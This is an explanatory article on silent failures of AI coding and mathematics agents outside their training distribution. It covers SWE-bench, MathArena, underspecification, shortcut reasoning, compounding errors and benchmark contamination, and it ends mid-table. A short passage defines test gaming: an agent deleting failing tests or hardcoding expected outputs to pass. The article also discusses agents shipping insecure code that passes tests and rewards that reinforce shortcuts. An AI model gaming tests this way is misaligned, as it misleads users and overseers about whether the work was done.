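# Silent reasoning failures of AI coding and mathematics agents outside their training distribution

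## What a silent off-distribution failure is

A silent off-distribution failure happens when an AI agent meets a task that differs from its model's training data, gets it wrong, and delivers a result that looks just like a correct one. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop. A mathematics agent works towards an answer or a proof, often with access to a computer. Agents now repair bugs in large software projects and solve competition mathematics, and they score well on many public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) in both fields. Their models were trained on enormous collections of existing code and text, and many benchmarks draw on the same kind of material.

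Ordinary programs can fail in this way too. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating on what remains. To find 3 in [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], it looks at 5, keeps the left half, looks at 1, moves right and finds 3. If the same numbers are in the order [7, 1, 9, 3, 5], it looks at 9 and discards the right half, which contains the 3. Then it looks at 7, has nothing left to search, and reports that 3 is absent. Every comparison was correct and the program ended normally, but the answer is wrong because the program assumes the list is sorted and never checks.

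This is a *silent failure*, a wrong result with no error, refusal, expressed doubt or failed check. If the program first checked the order, it would compare 7 with 1 and stop with an error message, which would be a *loud failure*. The user still would not know where the 3 is, but would know that something went wrong.

The silent version still gets some searches right. On the same scrambled list it finds 7 and 9, so a tester who tried only those two numbers would conclude that it can handle unsorted lists. Checking the order first defeats the purpose of binary search, because in a list of a million entries the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while the search itself needs only about 20 looks.

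### Training distribution and distribution shift

A manual can state in one line when binary search gives correct results, but nobody can write such a line for a language model. Researchers instead use the idea of a *training distribution*, which is the kinds of examples a model learned from and how often each kind appeared. A task is *off-distribution* when it differs from that distribution in a way that matters to the task. For a bug fix, new variable names should not matter, but an internal company library that the model never saw might.

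Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying such changes, give the idea a mathematical form. They treat data as a mixture of domains. In their code-completion dataset, for instance, each domain is one software repository. Training and test data are then

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d,$$

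where $P_d$ describes the examples within domain $d$ and the weights $q_d$ give each domain's share of the whole. A distribution shift is a change in the weights. Some shifts bring in domains that had no weight at all in training, such as repositories the model never saw. Others only alter the proportions of familiar ones. There is no sharp line between these cases, since a domain can be present in the training data but very rare, and so "off-distribution" is a matter of degree. For commercial models it is usually also a matter of inference, because the companies keep their training data secret.

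A lower score on new tasks does not prove that a distribution shift caused the drop. Koh and colleagues give the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the job harder even for a program trained on local photographs. To isolate the effect of the shift, researchers would train a second model on the new kind of data and compare the two on the same test. Outside researchers cannot do that with a frontier language model. Not every shift lowers performance. Koh and colleagues chose their datasets because performance dropped on them, and they list several others where it did not.

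According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, training on most of the public internet often helps a model carry over to new settings but doesn't remove the problem, because users will still bring a mix of laws, tools and programming interfaces that doesn't exactly match the training mix.

### What a coding agent does, and how SWE-bench tests it

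A coding agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the program that feeds the model text and carries out its commands. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop in which they work. The scaffold puts the user's request into a prompt, and the model generates a response. If the response includes a tool call, such as one to open a file or run a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

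*Socratic-SWE* (2026) prints the instructions for handling a bug report in one minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent: inspect the repository and find the relevant files, reproduce the problem, change only the source files that need it, run the visible tests, try edge cases, and leave a clean set of changes. These checks can fail to catch a misread report, because the agent can write a test based on the same misreading and its patch can pass that test.

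The best-known test of such agents is *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted and that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new tests before and after each human fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

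The agent receives the text of the issue and a pre-fix snapshot of the repository, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It does not see the *gold patch*, the human-written change that originally fixed the issue, or the *hidden tests* used to grade its work. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change. The others, called regression tests, already passed and must keep passing, to check that the change does not break something elsewhere. The task counts as solved only if all the hidden tests pass. For example, one issue from sympy, an algebra library, reports that the function kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test runs kernS on that text and compares the result with the correct expression.

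That example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was removed if any of them reported a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks screened. The final set has 500 tasks.

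Those 500 tasks have their own distribution. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half come from the web framework Django and over 80% from five projects. An experienced engineer could make about nine in ten of the fixes within an hour. They also point out that a score depends on both the model and the scaffold, since GPT-4o's score rose from 23% to 33.2% when the scaffold changed. The SWE-bench site therefore keeps a separate comparison in which every model runs in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

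The best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench, and by February 2026 the record on the Verified set was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had by then stopped reporting Verified scores because of faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training.

### Grading competition mathematics

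Some mathematics competitions, such as the American qualifying exam AIME, ask for a single final answer to each problem, while others, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, ask for proofs. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new competitions of both types soon after they took place. For final-answer problems, the model puts its result in a marked box, and a program converts it to a symbolic expression and checks whether it equals the official answer, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. Two human experts independently grade each proof on a points scheme, with credit for partial progress.

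Grading by final answer takes little effort, but it does not check the reasoning. Balunovic and colleagues warn that a model can reach the right number by recognising a pattern or by brute-force enumeration. Human grading of proofs catches this but is slow and expensive. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer edition of the platform, which adds a third method, in which the model writes its proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The difficult part is then translating the problem into Lean, and an expert has to review that translation.

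### Silent and loud failures in practice

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) examined how often coding agents fail silently by running four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and comparing how often they submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the hidden tests.

| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five submissions, all wrong |
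|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

These models are no longer the strongest, and the rates will have changed. The last column shows that when a model failed a task five times out of five, its wrong patches resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks do. Agreement between repeated runs would therefore have wrongly suggested that the patch was correct. In one case from astropy, an astronomy library, the accepted fix removed an automatic data conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it on all five runs, and GPT-5 made the same mistake.

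The hidden tests caught these patches, so the failures were not silent for Mehta, but they would have been for a user who had only the patch and a message that the work was done. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on which checks are in place. A failure can be silent or obvious whether or not the task is familiar. The astropy task, for example, is public and old enough that another Claude model, Opus 4.5, could recite its fix from memory when OpenAI prompted it to.

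Gemini's failure on a task from matplotlib, a plotting library, was loud. Five times, it repeated the same search commands until it hit the 250-step limit, and it never submitted anything. In mathematics, the strongest recent models have moved toward loud failure. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol presented all its wrong final answers on the August 2026 questions in MathArena as guesses.

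Agents themselves are also much better at noticing loud failures than silent ones. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials after an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% after a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. The second figure somewhat overstates how often they notice silent errors, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. An agent can therefore accept a silent error from one of its tools and base the rest of its work on it.

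### How the mix of tasks changes a score

An agent's score can fall a long way although nothing about the agent has changed. Suppose it solves 90% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones. On a benchmark with 80% familiar tasks its score is

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 80\%.$$

A company then puts it to work on its own code, where only 30% of the tasks are familiar:

$$0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 40\% = 55\%.$$

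This example again uses Koh and colleagues' mixture of domains, and gives each domain a success rate. The agent fails on 45 of the company's 100 tasks, compared with 20 out of 100 on the benchmark, and 42 of the 45 failures are on unfamiliar tasks.

A buyer cannot work out an agent's success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks from its overall score. An agent that solves 80% of both kinds would get the same 80% on the benchmark and would still solve 80% of tasks at the company. To tell the two agents apart, the buyer needs separate results for each kind of task. Real tasks do not divide neatly into these two groups, so someone has to decide what counts as familiar.

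### Why a score and production reliability can differ

Four things can make an agent do worse, or better, in production (real work for real users) than its benchmark score suggests: a task mix that includes unfamiliar tasks, checks that accept wrong work, checks that reject right work, and requirements the benchmark never tested.

In the calculation above, the company's problem is unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes benchmark tasks and a team's own tasks as two distributions with a small overlap. It warns that a model that excels at Django may be mediocre at an internal framework that looks like Django but works differently. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement.

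A check that accepts wrong work produces a *false pass*. The new hidden test for kernS checks only one expression, so a patch that fixed only that expression could pass. Brand and Denain note that a patch may pass every test in SWE-bench Verified and still introduce a bug that the tests do not cover. In mathematics, a lucky guess at the final answer also produces a false pass.

Checks that reject correct work lower the score. OpenAI found a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch fails if it uses a different name. The two kinds of grading error can also offset each other. If an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the tests reject 5 of its correct solutions and accept 10 of its 30 wrong ones, the score is 75. That is close to the true 70, even though 10 of the 75 accepted solutions are wrong.

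Agents can also fail to meet requirements that no test covers, such as team conventions, readability or security. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 confirmed cases in which agents wrote insecure code that passed its tests. In 42 of them, the agent kept a dangerous function call from the code it was given, often while renaming variables or adding a length check around the call. Some of these cases are borderline false passes, because the task's context indicated that a safeguard was necessary but the tests didn't check for one.

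Only unfamiliar tasks are a distribution shift; the other three can occur on tasks exactly like those in the training data. A failure is silent when a test suite, a grader or a busy reviewer accepts wrong work that a stricter check would have caught. If the checks are good, an agent that struggles off-distribution still wastes time and money, but its users find out that it is failing.

Deliberate cheating differs from all four. An agent cheats when it deletes a failing test, or writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, to pass without doing the task. Cheating may also produce a false pass, and nobody could tell it from a silent failure by the score alone. But the agents that misread the astropy issue were attempting the repair, and the binary search example with the 3 involved no deception, so better rules against tampering would not have changed either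 outcome.

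## Why a procedure can fit its training data and fail beyond it

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Suppose a program is trained on only those 40 cases to tell whether the result is prime. It could learn to look for divisors or to answer "prime" every time. Both rules get all 40 cases right. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so only the rule of looking for divisors gives the right answer.

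Machine learning researchers call this *underspecification*: the training data fit several rules that disagree on other inputs. To state it formally, let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the distribution of new inputs, and $y(x)$ the right answer for input $x$. The error rates of a rule $f$ are

$$R_P(f)=\Pr_{x\sim P}[f(x)\neq y(x)], \qquad R_Q(f)=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[f(x)\neq y(x)].$$

If two rules $f$ and $g$ agree on every input that $P$ can produce, then $R_P(f)=R_P(g)$, however far apart $R_Q(f)$ and $R_Q(g)$ are. More examples from $P$ therefore can't distinguish the two rules. In the prime example, let $Q$ be the numbers from 40 to 49. The formula gives a composite number at 40, 41, 44 and 49, so the error rate on $Q$ is 0 for the divisor search and 0.4 for the rule that always answers "prime". Because that rule gives the same answer every time, its four wrong answers look the same as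 its six right ones.

Both rules get the same training score, so which one a model learns depends on other factors, such as the structure of the network, the training method, or how easy each pattern is to learn.

There is a mathematical limit on the damage. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give the bound

$$R_Q(f) \le \hat R_P(f) + 2B\,\Delta(P,Q) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

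which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\hat R_P(f)$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible error on one example, and $\Delta(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of inputs. (The last term is the usual one for a rule chosen before anyone drew the examples. A model fitted to those examples needs a larger allowance.) In the prime example $P$ and $Q$ have no inputs in common, so $\Delta = 1$, and the bound allows an error rate of 2, which is more than everything. It allows this for the good rule and the bad rule alike. A large distance between training and use therefore means that a model could fail badly. Whether it does depends on the rule it learned.

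### Shortcuts that reach the right answer

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases for reasons that don't hold in general. For example, crossing out a digit that appears in both the numerator and the denominator correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4, but it also turns 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4.

The 16/64 trick is one of the examples in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how a small language model reaches correct answers to competition problems through bad reasoning. Four annotators sorted the faults into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was a step taken without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. There were 22 numerical coincidences like 16/64, 21 generalisations from a few cases, 18 unproved assumptions that happened to be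 true, and 15 mistakes that did not affect the answer. The remaining 21 were *Miracle Steps*, the paper's term for a correct result that appears with no valid derivation before it.

In one such solution, the model has to find every pair of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfies a certain equation. It gives the correct answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, so a grader that compares final answers would give it full marks. But the model tries two other pairs, finds that they lead to contradictions, and then writes down the correct pair without deriving it, checking it only for n = 1. To show that no other pair works, it miscalculates f(f(n)) as n², arrives at an equation that its own answer doesn't satisfy, and still concludes that its answer is the only solution.

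The model may have remembered the correct pair. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems solved by a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution. Mang and colleagues consider memorised answers a likely contributor, though the experiment doesn't prove it, and a memorised answer would not help with a really new problem.

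Larger models did this as well. On 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, the reasoning was also flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, because Mang and colleagues chose these problems to provoke flawed reasoning.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), distinguishes outright failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable when the task varies slightly. A model that relies on a shortcut belongs in the unstable group, since it scores well only while the shortcut happens to give correct answers.

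### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers train many reasoning models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes a number of solutions to each problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In coding, a set of tests can do the checking. In a widely used version of the method, GRPO, each solution earns a reward $R$ of 1 or 0, and the training signal is its *advantage*

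$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. A positive advantage makes a solution more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

A sound proof and a solution with a Miracle Step both receive a reward of 1, so training reinforces them equally. If the kernS issue were a training task, a patch that worked only for the one tested expression would receive the same reward as a general fix.

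Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training nevertheless favours sound reasoning on average. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $p$ the share of solutions with sound reasoning. Then $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$, and with many solutions per problem the average advantages approach

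$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed reasoning}.$$

Sound reasoning becomes more common in training as long as it is rewarded more often than unsound reasoning ($\alpha > \beta$). For example, if a share $p = 0.3$ of attempts use sound reasoning, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the mean reward $\mu$ is 0.41 and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.49. The average advantage is then +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for unsound reasoning.

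The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it groups all flawed reasoning together. Suppose that group includes a shortcut that is rare at first but reaches the right answer on 95% of the training problems. Its average advantage is (0.95 − 0.41)/0.49, or +1.10, which is higher than that of sound reasoning. Training would remove the clumsy errors and strengthen the shortcut, whether or not it works elsewhere.

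Experiments support both sides to some extent. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after this kind of training, and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt got both the answer and the reasoning right. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. The trained model did better for every number of attempts up to 1,024. But a lot of bad reasoning can remain after training. Mang and colleagues applied a similar standard to their small model on the 2024 AIME. After training on final answers, it solved 26.7% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. Training on a problem-specific marking scheme for the whole solution raised this to 62.6% and cut Miracle Steps by 71%.

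Developers still have a reason to reward outcomes. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that outcome rewards are reliable and hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy, whereas the models that score individual steps are themselves trained and can be biased or exploited. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise that uses step scores only to select training examples. It keeps correct answers with high-scoring steps and wrong answers with low-scoring steps. In their experiments, this improved both final answers and intermediate steps.

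### Experiments with known training data

Zhao and colleagues trained their models from scratch so that they would know exactly what the models had seen. The training data consisted of strings of two to six letters and two operations on them. One operation rotates each letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to carry out two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string. This is a simple version of a *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer.

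On combinations of operations from training, the models got 100% of the test cases exactly right. On a new combination of familiar operations they got 0.01%, and on combinations with an unfamiliar operation they got none. Separate scores for the steps and the answers show what went wrong:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
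| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Rotating a word twice by 13 places gives back the original word, so in the rotate–rotate test the model only had to copy its input. Zhao and colleagues found that it instead followed the closest pattern from training, rotate–shift. For APPLE, this gives a correct first step, NCCYR, but a wrong answer, CCYRN. In the last two rows of the table, the model again carries out the operations in the order it learned. Its written step is therefore wrong, but its answer is right because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order.

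Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Changing the question's format by adding, deleting or replacing a symbol also lowered accuracy, and additions lowered it most. The results were similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

These failures are very large, but the training was extremely narrow. A model trained only on four-letter strings has no evidence that length can vary, so the rule "always write four letters" fits its data perfectly. When Zhao and colleagues trained the models further, with examples of the missing combination making up about 0.015% of the data, the models quickly learned to handle it. This suggests that they failed because they had not seen the combination, rather than because they were generally unable to combine operations.

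### Combining familiar operations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) studied multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems. According to *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026), those experiments led to the suggestion that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cannot express functions composed of many steps. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) traced errors to the training task of predicting the next word, which favours probable outputs even when the right answer is improbable.

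Newer models weaken the claim about what transformers can express. A model that writes intermediate steps can provably compute more than one that answers immediately, because each step becomes input for the next. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests models on chains of equivalences. GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had error rates of about 1% even at the largest problem size reported. Among the models that answered without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash reached an error rate of about 22%, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy collapsed.

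Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on several of the older tasks. All three made more errors as the problems got larger, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Failure to find the method is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, which may instead come from small mistakes adding up.

### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. It therefore completes 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 8% of the time if each is 95% reliable. The chance of success falls to one half after $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that would hardly be visible on a test of single steps thus lets the agent complete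 a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that this calculation assumes a constant error rate and no correction of mistakes. To check it, they gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in one at a time. Most models were almost perfect on the first word, but Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

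The error rate also rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns and found that models made more mistakes when it contained more wrong totals. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a test of how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions.

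Raju and Netrapalli also found that the independence formula fits badly. They suggest that the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier text to use, is slightly off at each point, and that an error appears once the accumulated noise crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task $c$, a noise rate $r$, and a number $q$ that counts the plausible ways to go wrong. For $q = 2$ it reduces to

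$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r = 0.0001$, this gives 98% accuracy at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent, accuracy of 98% at length 50 would fall only to about 93% at length 200. Steady noise can therefore make accuracy collapse suddenly, even if the model doesn't change its approach. The full formula fitted most of their data, from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that the model switches methods as the numbers get longer, because the formula fitted once they prescribed a single method.

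#### Voting, testing and backtracking

An agent does not have to accept its first attempt at a step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model, sampled several answers, and accepted an answer once it was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability $p$ and there is one rival answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

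$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At 99% reliability per sample, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. The system completed it without an error, using relatively small models and no extended reasoning.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a certain step right 40% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes lowers its success on that step to about 16%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few, and the difficult moves differed between models. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini never solved the puzzle by voting on single moves. When it also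 worked out the next few moves before choosing one, it solved the puzzle in 76% of runs, because a bad move often led to a visible contradiction.

A coding agent can get similar information by running its program. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, a test catches 90% of the errors, and the agent goes back and tries again whenever the test fails. If the attempts are independent and the test never rejects correct work, the chance that a step ends up right is

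$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05\times 0.1} \approx 99.5\%,$$

and the chance that 50 steps all end up right rises from 8% to 77%. The probability of finishing no longer depends only on how often the agent makes a mistake. It also depends on how often the agent finds it.

All the remaining failures in this example are silent, because the agent has redone every step that failed a test. The calculation also overestimates the agent's success rate when an error and the test meant to catch it have the same cause, such as a misread bug report. The test then catches none of the resulting errors, and retrying doesn't help.

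### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets complex enough. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, block stacking and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. A simulator checked every move.

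Models without extended reasoning matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied between models, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of room left in their output limit. Giving them the algorithm made no real difference.

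Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections to Shojaee and colleagues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. The first was that Shojaee and colleagues had penalized models for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which is impossible. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, citing one that wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones, though Lawsen acknowledged that this test had few trials.

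The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases in a revised version. The argument about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that the errors come early. With eight disks the solution takes 255 moves, and the first illegal move typically comes at around the 40th, which a decision to stop writing can't explain.

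Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it handled 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but had serious trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three. The number of moves was evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

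The 2025 models' collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was real, but it is weak evidence about whether they understood the puzzle. They could write a program to solve it. Raju and Netrapalli shuffled the labels on the disks to rule out memorised solutions and supplied an explicit rule for each move. They got the same collapse, which they attribute to accumulated noise. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their test was meant to examine the reasoning itself, and that access to tools would defeat that purpose. That is a fair aim, but a coding agent that can write and run a program doesn't have to list a thousand moves itself.

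Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, with almost perfect accuracy but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suggest that larger examples of River Crossing are rare on the web, and so may be rare in the training data. This is plausible, but they could not inspect that data, and the puzzle's tight limits on who may be left with whom could also explain the difference.

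### Written reasoning and the computation behind an answer

Training on final answers does not require a chain of thought to record how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like such a record. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), describes it as uncertain whether such text reflects the underlying computation or is a plausible explanation made up afterwards. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which the final answer often stayed the same after researchers corrupted or removed some of the written steps. Their own letter puzzles produced wrong steps followed by right answers, and Miracle Steps show the same mismatch between steps and answers on competition problems.

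Written reasoning can still help a model reach its answer. In the adding task of Sinha and colleagues, large models that had to answer immediately couldn't add more than about six numbers, but the same kind of model could add many more when it wrote out its reasoning. A model that can't compute a long sum in a single step needs to write down the intermediate totals. If it can recall the answer to a well-known problem, it doesn't need the derivation, and the derivation can be wrong without affecting the result.

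Fluent writing is poor evidence that a model has learned a general procedure, because a model trained on mathematical prose can write convincingly whether or not its argument holds. A reader can check the written steps for errors, and if every step is valid, the proof is valid however the model found the answer. But a valid derivation of one answer doesn't show that the model would use the same method on the next problem. To find that out, researchers have to change the problem and see whether the answer changes as it should.

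### From small models to frontier models

Controlled experiments show that a network can score perfectly in training with a rule that fails on a slightly different task, and they identify which change caused the failure. They can't show how often this happens in a frontier model, which has seen many lengths, formats and combinations of operations. Each kind of variety eliminates some of the bad rules that fitted Zhao and colleagues' narrow data. If 0.015% of new data was enough to repair a small model, broad training may repair many gaps before anyone notices them.

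Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on their letter puzzles and saw similar trends, so the result is less likely to depend on size alone. But the models answered randomly before fine-tuning because their earlier training contained nothing useful for these puzzles, so they were again learning an unfamiliar task from a narrow set of examples. An agent repairing code in an unfamiliar library, by contrast, knows the programming language and many similar libraries, and it can read the documentation and run the tests. Its prior knowledge may carry over, or may lead it to use a familiar method that is wrong for this library.

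The long-task experiments have a similar limit. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, which may change with further training, not as inherent properties of transformers. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The mathematics of underspecification applies to those models too, but how often they learn the wrong rule has to be measured.

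## Do models remember the coding benchmark?

The simplest way for a model to fit a training example is to remember its answer. Models can do this with SWE-bench, because its issues and fixes have been on GitHub for years and developers train language models on code from GitHub. Researchers call it *contamination* when a benchmark's problems or solutions are in a model's training data.

Outside researchers can't search a commercial model's training data, so they look for indirect signs of memorization. They ask the model for details it could hardly work out for itself, or they compare its scores on old public tasks with those on new or private ones.

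### Naming the faulty file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models an issue's text and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file changed by the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

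Some of these answers need no memory at all, because 27% of the Verified issues contain path information. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculated a *filtered accuracy*, which leaves out issues that mention file paths or import statements. They ran the same test on five other sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Number | Best model | Average of ten models | Average, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
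| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 200 | 71% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Issues from seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 56% | 50% | 37% |
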